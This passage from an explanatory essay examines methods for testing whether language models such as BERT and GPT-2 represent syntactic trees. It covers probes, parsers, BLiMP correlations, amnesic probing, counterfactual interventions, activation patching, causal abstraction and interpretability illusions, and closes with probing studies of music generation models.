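S is the sentence, and BERT(S) is the full set of hidden states that BERT produces for it. Pimentel and colleagues also assume that BERT never produces exactly the same states for two different inputs, which is almost certainly true. In principle, one could then work out the sentence from the states, so the two contain the same amount of information. The hidden states therefore can't contain more information about a syntax tree than the words do, however well the network has been trained. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that probing for linguistic properties may not be a well-founded way to study networks.

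They still see a use for measuring how much the context of a word contributes. To do this, they compare the full state with c(h), a version reduced to the identity of the word:

G = I(T; h) − I(T; c(h))

In "love is blind", "love" is the subject, while in "greed can blind love" it is the object. The word alone can't distinguish these roles, so any information in the state that distinguishes them counts towards the gain, G.

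For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate than word identity in only five of the eleven languages tested. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so context adds little. For the type of dependency between two words, BERT did better in every language, but by at most 12%. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later found this comparison almost equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, both in theory and in practice. The two groups therefore disagree more about what the test measures than about how to test a probe.

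The best defence of simple probes is that they measure how accessible information is rather than how much there is. A network has a limited number of layers in which to use a state. If one linear map can recover the subject of a sentence from that state, a later layer could plausibly do so too, whereas recovering it from the words alone would take much more computation. Pimentel and colleagues agree that the field needs a precise definition of ease of extraction. Without one, using a linear probe relies on a reasonable guess about what information the rest of the network can use.

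### A probe or a parser?

Even two equally simple probes can give quite different scores. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, compared the structural probe with a parser that used the same linear map and the same number of adjustable values. The only difference was the training objective. The structural probe tries to match the tree distance between every pair of words, while the parser only tries to make the correct tree shorter than any other. Its error for a sentence is

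(total length of the correct tree) − (total length of the shortest tree)

Suppose the mapped distances in "The dogs near the cat bark" are 1.5 between "dogs" and "bark", 1.2 between "cat" and "bark", and 1 for each of the other four correct edges. The correct tree links "bark" to "dogs" and has a total length of 5.5. If all the other distances are larger, the shortest tree links "bark" to "cat" and has a length of 5.2, so the error is 0.3. Training then moves "bark" closer to "dogs" and away from "cat". Once the correct tree is the shortest, the error is zero, whether "near" and "bark" are 3 units apart or 20.

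On multilingual BERT, the parser had a higher UUAS than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, including English, where it led by 11.1 points. The structural probe did better in all nine languages on another measure, which compares the ranking of the mapped distances with the ranking of the tree distances. The average gap on this measure almost disappeared when the researchers first turned each set of distances into a tree and recalculated the distances from that tree.

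Pimentel and colleagues would allow a probe any complexity, but Hall Maudslay and colleagues conclude that it should be kept simple and otherwise designed like an ordinary parser. Their advice makes sense if the aim is to find as many edges as possible. But the structural probe tests a stronger claim, that distances throughout the sentence match the tree, whereas the parser can succeed by separating near pairs from far ones. The 11-point gap also means that a UUAS of 70% doesn't measure the share of syntax that a network represents, because another equally simple method might find 80% in the same states.

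### Surface features that agree with the tree

A probe can pass a control task and still rely on features that only partly match the tree. In "The dogs near the cat bark", linking each article and preposition to the next noun finds three of the five edges. Such shortcuts work in many sentences because articles nearly always come shortly before their nouns. A probe can also use word meaning, since "dogs" and "bark" often occur together.

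Nonsense sentences remove the clues that meaning gives about syntax. Researchers call them Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem, which puts invented words into ordinary English grammar. "The blicks near the wug florp" has the same tree as the dogs sentence, and "the" and "near" still mark its structure, but there is no learned association between "blicks" and "florp" to help the probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hall Maudslay and Cotterell as evidence that syntax probes fail to generalise to such sentences. This suggests that the probes had partly relied on meaning. However, the invented words are also new to the network, so its own states may be less accurate than usual, and a lower score doesn't show how much of the problem lies with the probe.

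Distance between words is a shortcut that is easier to measure. Diego-Simón and colleagues (2025) tested the structural and polar probes on web text and on 80,000 artificial sentences. Some of the artificial sentences had adverbs between the subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". The adverbs increase the distance without adding another noun that could be mistaken for the subject. A distance of three words lowered the probes' accuracy on the subject–verb edge by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly as the distance grew, perhaps because it also had to learn the type of each edge.

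In the web text, the probes also did worse on edges deeper in the tree, and for heads at depth 10 they were no better than untrained distances between the raw hidden states. To separate depth from distance, the researchers used sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". "Fox" and "protects" are always adjacent in this pattern, but adding clauses pushes them deeper into the tree. Accuracy on this innermost pair fell as clauses were added. But distance had a stronger effect than depth. Within a single sentence, the probes did better on the inner pairs than on the outer ones because the inner subjects were closer to their verbs.

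They also measured surprisal, which is high when a language model gives a low probability to the next word. It had little effect on whether the probes found an edge. Diego-Simón and colleagues take this as a sign that probes should work better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deep dependencies. This seems to conflict with the Jabberwocky result, but that test used words like "florp", which lack the familiar meaning and grammatical use that even an unexpected word in web text has.

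The probes did far better than a baseline that used only word positions, which counts against the simple explanation that they mostly link nearby words and make a few corrections. Their preference for short links may also come from their training data instead of the network. The distance effect is a good reason to doubt a probe's output for a particular long link, but it doesn't show that the network has stopped representing the subject.

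### Information that the network may not use

Hidden states can also carry information that doesn't help the network with its task. Belinkov describes experiments in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained networks on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. If every sentence has a plural subject, information about the subject's number can't help. Probes could still learn to predict such properties from the networks' hidden states. A network has to distinguish many words for other reasons, and a probe can use those distinctions to predict the property.

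If probes measured the syntax that networks rely on, we might expect models with higher probe scores to make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on their 32 models, using the structural, orthogonal and head-word probes. For each model, they trained the probes on newspaper sentences and chose the best layer. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they first subtracted each word's initial list of numbers from its later hidden states.

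Graichen and colleagues measured grammatical performance with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs covering 13 grammatical phenomena. The sentences in each pair differ minimally, and only one is acceptable. They give the example of "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence, so guessing would score 50%. Programs generate the sentences from templates, which makes models easy to compare but limits the benchmark to grammar that can be tested with such pairs.

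Agarwal and colleagues then ran each probe on the acceptable BLiMP sentences and fitted a straight line across the models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

The slope β₁ is how much BLiMP accuracy rises per unit of probe score. The adjusted R² is the share of the variation in accuracy between models that the line explains, with a correction that can make it negative when the line explains almost nothing.

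They also trained a control probe on something other than syntax. It predicts how far apart two words with the same part of speech, such as "gate" and "farm", are in GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors based on which words tend to occur together. They trained it separately on the layers chosen for the structural and head-word probes. Some models may have better hidden states in every respect, which would raise both their probe scores and their BLiMP accuracy. If so, the control probe's scores should predict BLiMP accuracy too.

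| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

None of the syntax probes had a statistically significant relationship with overall BLiMP accuracy. The only significant relationship was for the control probe, which was not trained on syntax, and it explained little of the variation.

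The results for individual phenomena were similar. After a correction for testing many phenomena at once, the structural and orthogonal probes predicted accuracy only on anaphor agreement, the choice between words like "themselves" and "herself", where they explained 27% and 36% of the variation. But the control probe explained 30% of the variation in accuracy on irregular word forms, which also should have had nothing to do with its task. An isolated match between a probe and a phenomenon is therefore weak evidence that the tree explains the model's performance. None of the syntax probes had a significant relationship with accuracy on subject–verb agreement, where a tree edge should matter most.

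A structural probe might score well on a whole tree but miss the one edge that determines which of two sentences is acceptable. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical edge joins "prints" to "aggravate". Agarwal and colleagues tested four difficult sets of sentences, two on subject–verb agreement and two on words like "what" that belong with a later verb. For each sentence, they checked whether the probe found the critical edge and whether the model preferred the acceptable version. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched for only about 40–60% of sentences in most models.

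How low this is depends on how often each one succeeds. If the probe is right with probability a and the model with probability b, and the two are unrelated, they will match with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two unrelated outcomes are expected to match 50% of the time if either one is a success half the time, and 82% of the time if both are successes 90% of the time. Many models performed poorly on these sentences, so a match near 50% is roughly what unrelated outcomes would produce.

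Distance may explain part of the mismatch. "Prints" and "aggravate" are four positions apart, and Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes often miss edges this long. The model might have tracked the subject correctly in a sentence where the probe failed.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the sentences that each model got right with those it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher UUAS on the sentences they got right. They conclude that probing does not predict how well models perform on grammar, and that direct tests of behaviour remain the best measure.

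### What the missing correlation does not show

These results are strong evidence against using a probe score to rank models by grammatical ability, but much weaker evidence that the models don't use trees.

All 32 models might carry enough of the tree to choose the right verb. Their UUAS could then differ because of other edges, such as those to adverbial clauses, that have little effect on BLiMP. UUAS and BLiMP scores would then be uncorrelated across models, even if every model relied on its tree to choose the verb. A comparison between models can't rule this out, because it doesn't test how any one model uses its states.

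The sample of 32 models is also small. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and its slope has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.04 to 0.30. The data are therefore consistent with no relationship, but also with one in which models that score ten points higher on UUAS score about three points higher on BLiMP. The same correlation would have been significant with about 50 models. The models are also not fully independent, since many are different sizes of the same design, including four each from GPT-2, Pythia and T5.

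Differences between designs could also hide a relationship between probe scores and BLiMP scores. Models that read from left to right can score a sentence by adding up the log probabilities of its words, but models like BERT have to be scored by hiding each word in turn. If one design tends to have higher probe scores and another has an advantage on BLiMP, a line fitted to all the models together could be flat even if the two scores were related within each design.

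The relationship may still exist in some cases. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which models behaved more consistently with a property when the property was easier to extract, as measured by description length. But even a strong correlation would not have shown that models use the trees, because better-trained models could have both clearer trees and better grammar without using the trees to produce the grammar. To find out, researchers need to change a model's states, which only 19% of the studies in Graichen and colleagues' review do.

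### Predicting the states from the features

Another weakness of ordinary probes is that they test one property at a time. Word identity and part of speech are so closely related that a probe trained on either can succeed by using information about the other. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an encoding probe, which reverses the direction by predicting the numbers in the hidden state from a list of known features.

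The features for BERT fall into two groups. The lexical group describes each word with a fixed vector that ignores the rest of the sentence. The syntactic group contains its part of speech, its type of dependency, its depth in the tree, the depth of the whole tree, the word's position and the sentence's length. A linear model predicts the hidden states from both groups, and the researchers measure the share of variation it fails to explain:

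UV = 1 − R²

They then remove one group of features, retrain the model and measure how much UV rises. Suppose the full model leaves 40% of the variation unexplained, and this rises to 43% without the syntactic features. The lexical features could not account for those three percentage points. If the syntactic features had only repeated information in the word vectors, removing them would have made no difference.

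For BERT, removing either group of features increased the unexplained variation, and removing the lexical features increased it more. The same was true of wav2vec2, a network trained on recorded speech, but both effects were smaller. Shen and colleagues conclude that the networks encode syntactic information beyond what the words alone can explain.

The method controls for correlations between the listed features, especially between words and their grammatical categories. However, it does not isolate tree structure, because the syntactic group also includes position and sentence length, and these two surface features could account for some or all of the group's contribution. Removing only the depth and dependency features would be a better test of tree structure. The word vectors may also describe the words incompletely, in which case some of the effect attributed to part of speech could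 come from the individual words.

The encoding probe also shows that ordinary probes can read information that makes up very little of a state. After the researchers adapted wav2vec2 to identify speakers, ordinary probes could still read speech sounds from its top layers with some success, but features describing those sounds explained almost none of the variation there. The network may still have used the sounds, since a small signal can have a large effect. In a language model, whether the subject is singular or plural might account for a tiny part of the hidden state at "cat" and still determine whether the next word is "bark" or "barks".

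## Does the network use the structure that can be read out of it?

Researchers change hidden states in two main ways to test whether a network uses the information that a probe finds. They can erase a property and measure how much worse the network does, or they can give the property a different value and check for a particular change in the output. Both methods test Harding's condition that the network use the information, but the second also helps show what the information is.

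### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical information from BERT's hidden states and measured how well it could still predict words. They began with a linear probe for a property such as part of speech. In the simplest case, such a probe looks along one direction w, of length 1, and w · h is how far the state h extends in that direction. The researchers subtracted this component:

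h′ = h − (w · h) w

The new state has no component along w, so this probe can't predict the property from it. A second probe might still predict the property from another direction, so the researchers trained one, removed its direction too, and repeated the process until a new linear probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

For twelve broad parts of speech, this took 22 rounds and removed 264 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's final layer. Removing that many dimensions could harm the network whatever information they held, so the researchers also tried removing 264 random directions. BERT normally predicted 94.1% of the words correctly, which is high because the words were visible in its input. Accuracy fell to 89.7% without the random directions and to 61.9% without the part-of-speech directions. This 28-point difference is good evidence that BERT used something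 in the directions the probes had found.

The errors were also the kind that losing part-of-speech information should cause. In a version where the researchers hid each word, so that BERT had to infer it from context, removing this information cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Grammar often leaves one or two options for a determiner and thousands for a noun, so knowing the part of speech should help more with determiners. After the removal, BERT predicted "rotate" in some sentences where it had predicted "and".

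Elazar and colleagues also conclude that dependency information is important for predicting words, but their results are much weaker evidence for it. They erased the type of relation that links a word to its head, such as "subject", which meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions. This lowered BERT's accuracy to 7.1%, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 12.3%. When the words were hidden from BERT, the two accuracies were identical.

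Phrase boundaries gave the opposite result. A probe could tell whether a phrase began at a given word 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after the researchers removed this information. BERT may not need phrase boundaries in its final layer, especially when its input includes the word it has to predict. When those words were hidden, removing the boundaries from the middle layers harmed its predictions more. A property can therefore still be easy to read in a later layer after the network has finished using it.

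A lack of damage is also hard to interpret because the method removes only what a linear probe can find. After the researchers erased part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers recovered most of it. The later layers must have reconstructed it from what remained.

Even when erasing a property clearly hurts a network's performance, we learn little about what the network does with that property. Almost any account of how BERT works implies that it will do worse without parts of speech.

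### Changing a property

In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" agrees with "skater" because the verb lies outside the relative clause "the officers love". In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) altered BERT's hidden state at the verb so that probes would classify the verb as inside the clause. If BERT uses the clause boundary to choose the verb, this change should make it more likely to predict "are", which agrees with "officers".

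The researchers first trained linear probes to distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them, using pairs such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". "Book" is inside a relative clause only in the first sentence, but the words around it are almost the same in both, so the probes could not succeed by recognising the word or its position. The researchers put all the verbs in the past tense so that the probes would not pick up whether a verb was singular or plural.

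This gave eight directions at right angles to one another. If each w has length 1 and points towards "inside", and r is the part of the state that lies outside these directions, the two altered states are

h(inside) = r + 4 Σ |w · h| w

h(outside) = r − 4 Σ |w · h| w

The absolute values make all eight components point the same way, and the factor of four strengthens the change. The researchers report similar trends with other factors.

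To measure the effect, they compared the probabilities of "is" and "are":

P(error) = P(wrong verb) / (P(wrong verb) + P(right verb))

They had stated in advance which sentences should change.

| Sentence | Predicted effect of marking the verb as inside the clause | Largest effect found |
|---|---|---|
| The officers that love the skater are nice | More errors | 14 percentage points more |
| The officers that love the skaters are nice | None | No significant change |
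| The officer is nice | None | No significant change |

The 14-point increase came from changing layer 7. Probes could read the clause boundary accurately in all twelve layers, but only changes to layers 5 to 8 produced the predicted pattern. Changing eight random directions had very small effects that did not match the predictions.

Marking the verb as outside the clause should have reduced errors, but the reduction was at most two percentage points and could have been chance. BERT's average probability of error was only 8% before the change, so it had little room to improve. The reduction reached 16 points among the sentences that BERT originally got wrong, but this is weaker evidence because almost any disturbance might move the output towards the right answer in sentences chosen for their errors.

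Changing a property supports a more specific claim about what the network represents than erasing it does, because the researcher can predict which sentences will change and how. If the eight directions had carried the number of the noun, altering them should have affected "The officer is nice". If the alteration had only damaged the network's state, errors should also have risen when both nouns were plural. The results count against both explanations.

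They do not show that BERT follows English grammar in full. A verb inside the clause "the officers love" would agree with "officers", so grammar requires the predicted switch to "are". But in "the officers that love the skater", a verb inside the clause would also agree with "officers", because "that" stands for the officers, so grammar doesn't predict more errors in this sentence. Nor does it predict more for passive clauses such as "the conspiracy welcomed by the employee", or for three of the study's five types of relative clause in all. A simpler rule, to agree with a noun on the verb's own side of the boundary, predicts more errors for all five. The headline figures average over the five types, so they fit the simpler rule at least as well as they fit English grammar.

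Directions that the researchers found using one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types, though less strongly. This suggests that BERT marks clause boundaries in a way that is partly shared across types. But the property has only two values, inside or outside a relative clause. Ravfogel and colleagues note that representing nested clauses would require at least a number for the depth.

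*What if This Modified That?* (2021) tests whether a model uses information about a whole parse tree, using sentences with two possible parses. The researchers altered the hidden states of a model that fills in missing words, so that a probe would read one parse or the other. When they used probes that measure distances between words in the tree, the model's predictions shifted toward words that fit the new parse. In one set of sentences, for example, altering the states to match the parse that called for a plural word made plural words more likely. Alterations based on a probe for depth in the tree had no consistent effect, although Hewitt and Manning's depth and distance probes describe the same trees. Probes with several layers worked better than linear ones, so a single linear map may miss some of what the model uses.

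### A tree that is still under construction

Most of this work uses models that see the whole sentence at once, and *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) points out that such models do not process a sentence incrementally. A model that reads from left to right has a harder problem, because it may have to predict the next word before the words so far determine the tree. In "Even though the band left the party", "the party" may be the object of "left" or, if the next words are "went on", the subject of a new clause.

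Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, applied the structural probe to GPT-2 as it read such sentences. Before GPT-2 reached "went", the probe linked "party" to "left". The state for "went" was then closer to the state for "party" than the state for "left" was, so the shortest tree through all the words linked "party" to "went". The parse changed even though GPT-2 cannot change its states for words it has already read.

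The structural probe always joins all the words into one tree, so it cannot describe a sentence with unattached parts. The researchers therefore trained probes that imitate a parser with a stack. At each step, such a parser either adds the next word to the stack or joins the top two items with an edge. After "The dogs near the cat", it can attach "the" and "near" to "cat", then "cat" to "dogs". The stack then holds only the root symbol and "dogs", with the other four words below "dogs" in the tree, so "bark" can join directly to "dogs".

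The probe that parsed best used a small neural network to choose each step from GPT-2's states for the top two words on the stack. It attached words more accurately than either a probe that used only distances and depths or one with no explicit stack. The researchers suggest that GPT-2's representation of syntax may be stack-like. However, their program kept the stack, and GPT-2 supplied only the states of the words. The comparison is better evidence that a stack helps a parser read those states than that GPT-2 maintains one.

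Eisape and colleagues also report using their probes to change GPT-2's states and steer its behaviour. Unlike the parsing scores, this shows that what the probes read can affect the model's predictions. But the ambiguity in these sentences mainly concerns where one phrase attaches, and a network could track that without a stack for the whole sentence.

### Swapping states between sentences

In an interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, researchers run the network on a source sentence and save a hidden state. They then run it on a base sentence and replace all or part of the original state with the saved values.

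Suppose the hypothesis is that the network chooses between "bark" and "barks" with this two-step algorithm:

1. Set S to the number of the subject, singular or plural.
2. Choose "bark" if S is plural and "barks" if S is singular.

The base sentence is "The dogs near the cat", and the hypothesis is that some part of the hidden state at "cat" carries S. Researchers swap only that part, and choose source sentences that distinguish S from other properties. Swapping the entire state would be a poor test because, in the last layer, it would replace everything the network uses to predict the next word. The network would then give the source sentence's prediction whatever the state contained. The next table gives the verb that should follow "The dogs near the cat" after each swap, depending on what the swapped part carries.

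| Source sentence | If it carries the subject's number | If it carries the first noun's number | If it carries the nearest noun's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog near the cat | barks | barks | barks |
| The dogs near the cats | bark | bark | bark |
| The dog near the cats | barks | barks | bark |
| Near the dogs the cat | barks | bark | barks |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the hypothesis predicts:

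IIA = (number of swaps with the predicted output) / (number of swaps)

If the network answers "barks", "bark", "barks" and "bark", its accuracy is 75% for the subject's number, 100% for the first noun's and 50% for the nearest noun's. Without the last source sentence, the subject and first-noun hypotheses would have tied at 100%. A high score is therefore more informative when the source sentences are more varied.

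S can be carried by a combination of numbers in the hidden state that also carry other information. In a state with only two numbers, for example, their difference might be positive for a plural subject and negative for a singular one, while their sum carries something else. Suppose the base state is (5, 1), with a sum of 6 and a difference of 4, and the source state is (3, 5), with a sum of 8 and a difference of −2. To swap S without changing the other property, the researcher keeps the base's sum of 6 and takes the source's difference of −2, which changes both numbers and gives the state (2, 4).

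Real states have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody knows in advance which combination to swap. Distributed alignment search rotates the state, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates it back. It trains the rotation so that the swap makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts. Like a probe, the rotation is trained on correct answers, so researchers have to test it on sentences it was not trained on.

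Even 100% accuracy in this example would support only a claim about the subject's number. A hypothesis about the tree would need a variable that specifies which noun is the subject.

### Reading content from causal role

Causal abstraction is the general relation that these experiments test for. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. Each has a set of variables and a rule for computing each variable from others, and a researcher can intervene by fixing a variable at a chosen value. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if there is a translation τ from network states to values in the algorithm, and a matching ω between interventions, such that

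τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. L is the network and H the algorithm. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher makes the matching intervention on the algorithm and runs that. In the dogs example, swapping in the state from "The dog near the cats" must have the same effect as setting S to "singular", so both sides must give "barks". Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often the two sides agree about the final output.

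Geiger and colleagues use this relation to explain how a state in the middle of a network gets its content. They assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents, here the words of the sentence and the two verb forms. Within the algorithm, S then meets Harding's three conditions. It carries information about the subject's number, the second step uses that information, and S can be wrong, as when someone sets it to "singular" although the subject is "dogs". If the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, the part of the network corresponding to S has the same causes and effects, so it inherits the content "number of the subject".

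This is a strong argument for reading content from causal role, because it ties the content to what comes before and after the state. A probe for the subject's grammatical number tests only its connection to what comes before. The argument also allows for a quite abstract vehicle, such as the difference between two numbers in the example above.

The account has more trouble explaining error. Suppose a network handles every subject correctly except "police", which it treats as singular. An algorithm whose variable means "the number of the subject, or singular if the subject is 'police'" matches the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network makes no mistake about the variable. To say that the network misrepresents the number of "police", we have to prefer the simpler algorithm, whose variable just means "the number of the subject", even though it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues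 accept this and suggest that simpler algorithms may explain and predict more. So causal role determines what a state represents only when combined with a judgement about which algorithm gives the better explanation.

### Can any algorithm fit any network?

If the researcher may use any translation between network and algorithm, the relation becomes almost empty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, at least for interventions whose values come from real inputs. The proof requires five assumptions:

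- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of words are.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The researchers argue that these are reasonable for ordinary networks, although the third can fail in theory. They also prove that the second almost certainly holds for untrained transformers, if we ignore rounding.

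An absurd algorithm makes the result easier to see. It sets a variable L to "odd" or "even", depending on the number of letters in the sentence so far. It computes a second variable, K, directly from the sentence. K is the same as L if the subject is singular and the opposite if it is plural. The algorithm chooses "barks" if L and K match and "bark" if they differ. For example, "The dogs near the cat" has 17 letters and a plural subject, so L is odd, K is even, and the algorithm correctly chooses "bark". It always chooses the right verb, although the number of letters has nothing to do with agreement.

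If we change L to "even" and leave K alone, the two match, so the algorithm chooses "barks". According to the theorem, we can find a translation under which some part of the network carries L and changing that part switches the verb in this way. A researcher who set no limits on the translation could then report that the network chooses verbs by counting letters.

The proof builds this translation layer by layer. Because each sentence produces its own state, an unrestricted map can identify the sentence from the state, calculate L and put it in its own coordinate, while keeping everything else in the remaining coordinates. When the researcher changes L, the map back to the network can return a state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The map can therefore perform all the steps the researcher attributes to the network. A rotation cannot do this, because it only combines numbers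 already in the state and can't compute new properties from them.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They gave language models from the Pythia family unfinished sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". In their algorithm, one variable records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, and this determines which name comes next. They aligned the algorithm with the models using either rotations or reversible neural networks, which are non-linear maps that can be run backwards.

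A reversible eight-layer network, used as the alignment map, reached nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy at every stage of training a model with 410 million parameters, even at the start, when all the model's weights were random. The model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The same algorithm could also be aligned with two smaller models that never learned the task. These models don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem occurs in more cases than the proof covers. High accuracy with a map this flexible is no evidence that the network follows the algorithm.

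The accuracy of linear maps, by contrast, rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only when training was complete. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think that the model encodes the variable linearly, but that they can't justify this formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they too may have learned some of the answer themselves.

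### Why not allow only linear maps?

Researchers could respond by allowing only rotations, but this assumes that networks encode information linearly. The assumption has held up well so far. Geiger and colleagues write that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations. For syntax, Sutter and colleagues cite a 2021 study by White and colleagues in which a non-linear structural probe did better than the linear one with the same number of parameters. Researchers who allow only linear maps may therefore miss some of the structure, but without any limit they can find whatever structure they propose. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma in their title, and it repeats the earlier disagreement over how powerful a probe should be.

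Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They also accept that a network implements every algorithm that such a map can align with it, because the map lets a researcher control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they argue that not every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. We usually want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after further training, and we can't learn that from a map that only fits the cases already tested.

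The experiments give this reply some support. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, accuracy was low. A map that matched how the model itself keeps track of names should have worked on the new ones. In the dogs example, researchers could train the map on "dogs" and "cats", then test it on "senators" and on subjects with relative clauses. If swapping S still produced the right verb, the letter-counting explanation would be much less plausible, because a map that only stored the answers would have none for the new sentences.

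Geiger and colleagues claim too much when they also say that the required maps were very hard to find and that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. Sutter and colleagues tried three algorithms on a simpler task, which was to decide whether the items matched in both of two pairs or differed in both. Non-linear maps aligned two of the algorithms almost perfectly with a trained network. Accuracy stayed near 50% only for the third, which copied the first item. In networks with random connections, non-linear maps still reached over 80% for one of the algorithms. The better reply is that the maps may fail on new cases, and researchers have to check this each time.

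The choice of map also affects which layers seem to represent a variable. With linear maps, accuracy on the simpler task dropped sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the network no longer kept the comparisons there in a usable form. The drop disappeared with non-linear maps. A claim that a network represents the subject in one layer but not in another may therefore hold only for linear maps.

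### Changing the output by another route

Problems remain even when researchers use only linear maps. In a 2024 paper described by Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping part of a state can change the output by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the property the researcher had in mind. They call this an interpretability illusion.

A made-up state with two numbers, x and y, shows how this can happen. Suppose x is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, but no later layer uses it. The other number, y, is always 0 in ordinary sentences, but a negative value would make later layers produce "barks". The network normally uses something other than x and y to determine whether the verb should be singular or plural.

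Swapping x alone has no effect because nothing uses it, and swapping y alone has no effect because it is 0 in both sentences. But the researcher can also swap the sum x + y while keeping the difference x − y. The base state for "dogs" is (1, 0) and the source state for "dog" is (−1, 0), so the new state has a sum of −1 and a difference of 1, which makes it (0, −1). Since y is now negative, the network chooses "barks". This swap has the predicted effect every time, even though the network normally uses neither x nor y to choose the verb.

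Wu and colleagues, who include Atticus Geiger, an author of the earlier paper, replied in 2024 that these illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. On the second point, changing the sum x + y in the example does control the verb, which is enough for a researcher interested only in control. But it is a mistake to conclude that the network normally chooses verbs this way, because the state (0, −1) never occurs when it reads a sentence.

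Researchers can check for this problem by comparing the altered states with ones the network produces by itself, and by testing the components of a direction separately. In a large network, a direction combines hundreds of numbers and can be split in endless ways, so testing components can find an illusion more easily than it can rule one out. The swap is stronger evidence if erasing the same direction also makes the network worse at choosing verbs. But in the made-up example, erasing the sum x + y would change the state for "dogs" from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5) and make the network choose "barks", so that test alone would be misleading too. Erasing x and y separately would leave the verb unchanged, which would show that the network gets it from somewhere else.

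## What has been found inside networks trained on music?

Researchers have used the same methods on networks trained on music. Some work with recorded sound, which an audio codec first turns into tokens. Others are symbolic, meaning they read and write notes or chord names. Nearly all the studies look for labels, such as the chord, key or tempo of a passage. Finding a label doesn't show that a network represents nested structure, because the network can represent the label "C major" for a bar without relating the bar's notes to one another in a tree.

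### Chords and tempo in recorded sound

*Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?* (Wei, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) tested two models that generate audio, OpenAI's Jukebox and Meta's MusicGen. The researchers made SynTheory, a collection of synthetic clips that each present one concept in isolation. The chord clips, for example, play major, minor, diminished and augmented chords on all twelve roots, in three inversions and on 92 instruments. Every combination occurs, so a probe can't infer the chord type from the instrument, as it might with real recordings.

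They averaged each layer's hidden states over a four-second clip and trained a small neural probe to name the concept from that average. For comparison, they trained probes on ordinary acoustic measurements of the same clips. One of these is chroma, the amount of energy in each of the twelve pitch classes (C, C♯, D and so on, in any octave), which a short program can calculate from the sound. The table gives accuracy in per cent for every concept except tempo, for which it gives the share of variation that the probe explains.

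| Concept | Jukebox | MusicGen (small) | Chroma alone | All acoustic measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 95.1 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 94.1 |
| Intervals | 99.5 | 99.5 | 82.0 | 99.7 |
| Scales | 97.8 | 94.9 | 98.9 | 97.2 |
| Chords | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Chord progressions | 97.1 | 94.2 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| Time signatures | 100.0 | 91.1 | 67.2 | 83.3 |
| Tempo | 0.993 | 0.969 | 0.847 | 0.947 |

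Chroma features, which are computed without a trained music model, can be used to identify the type of chord 99.4% of the time. Jukebox's representations give 99.7%, which is very weak evidence that the model learned anything about chords from training. The evidence is similarly weak for notes, intervals and scales.

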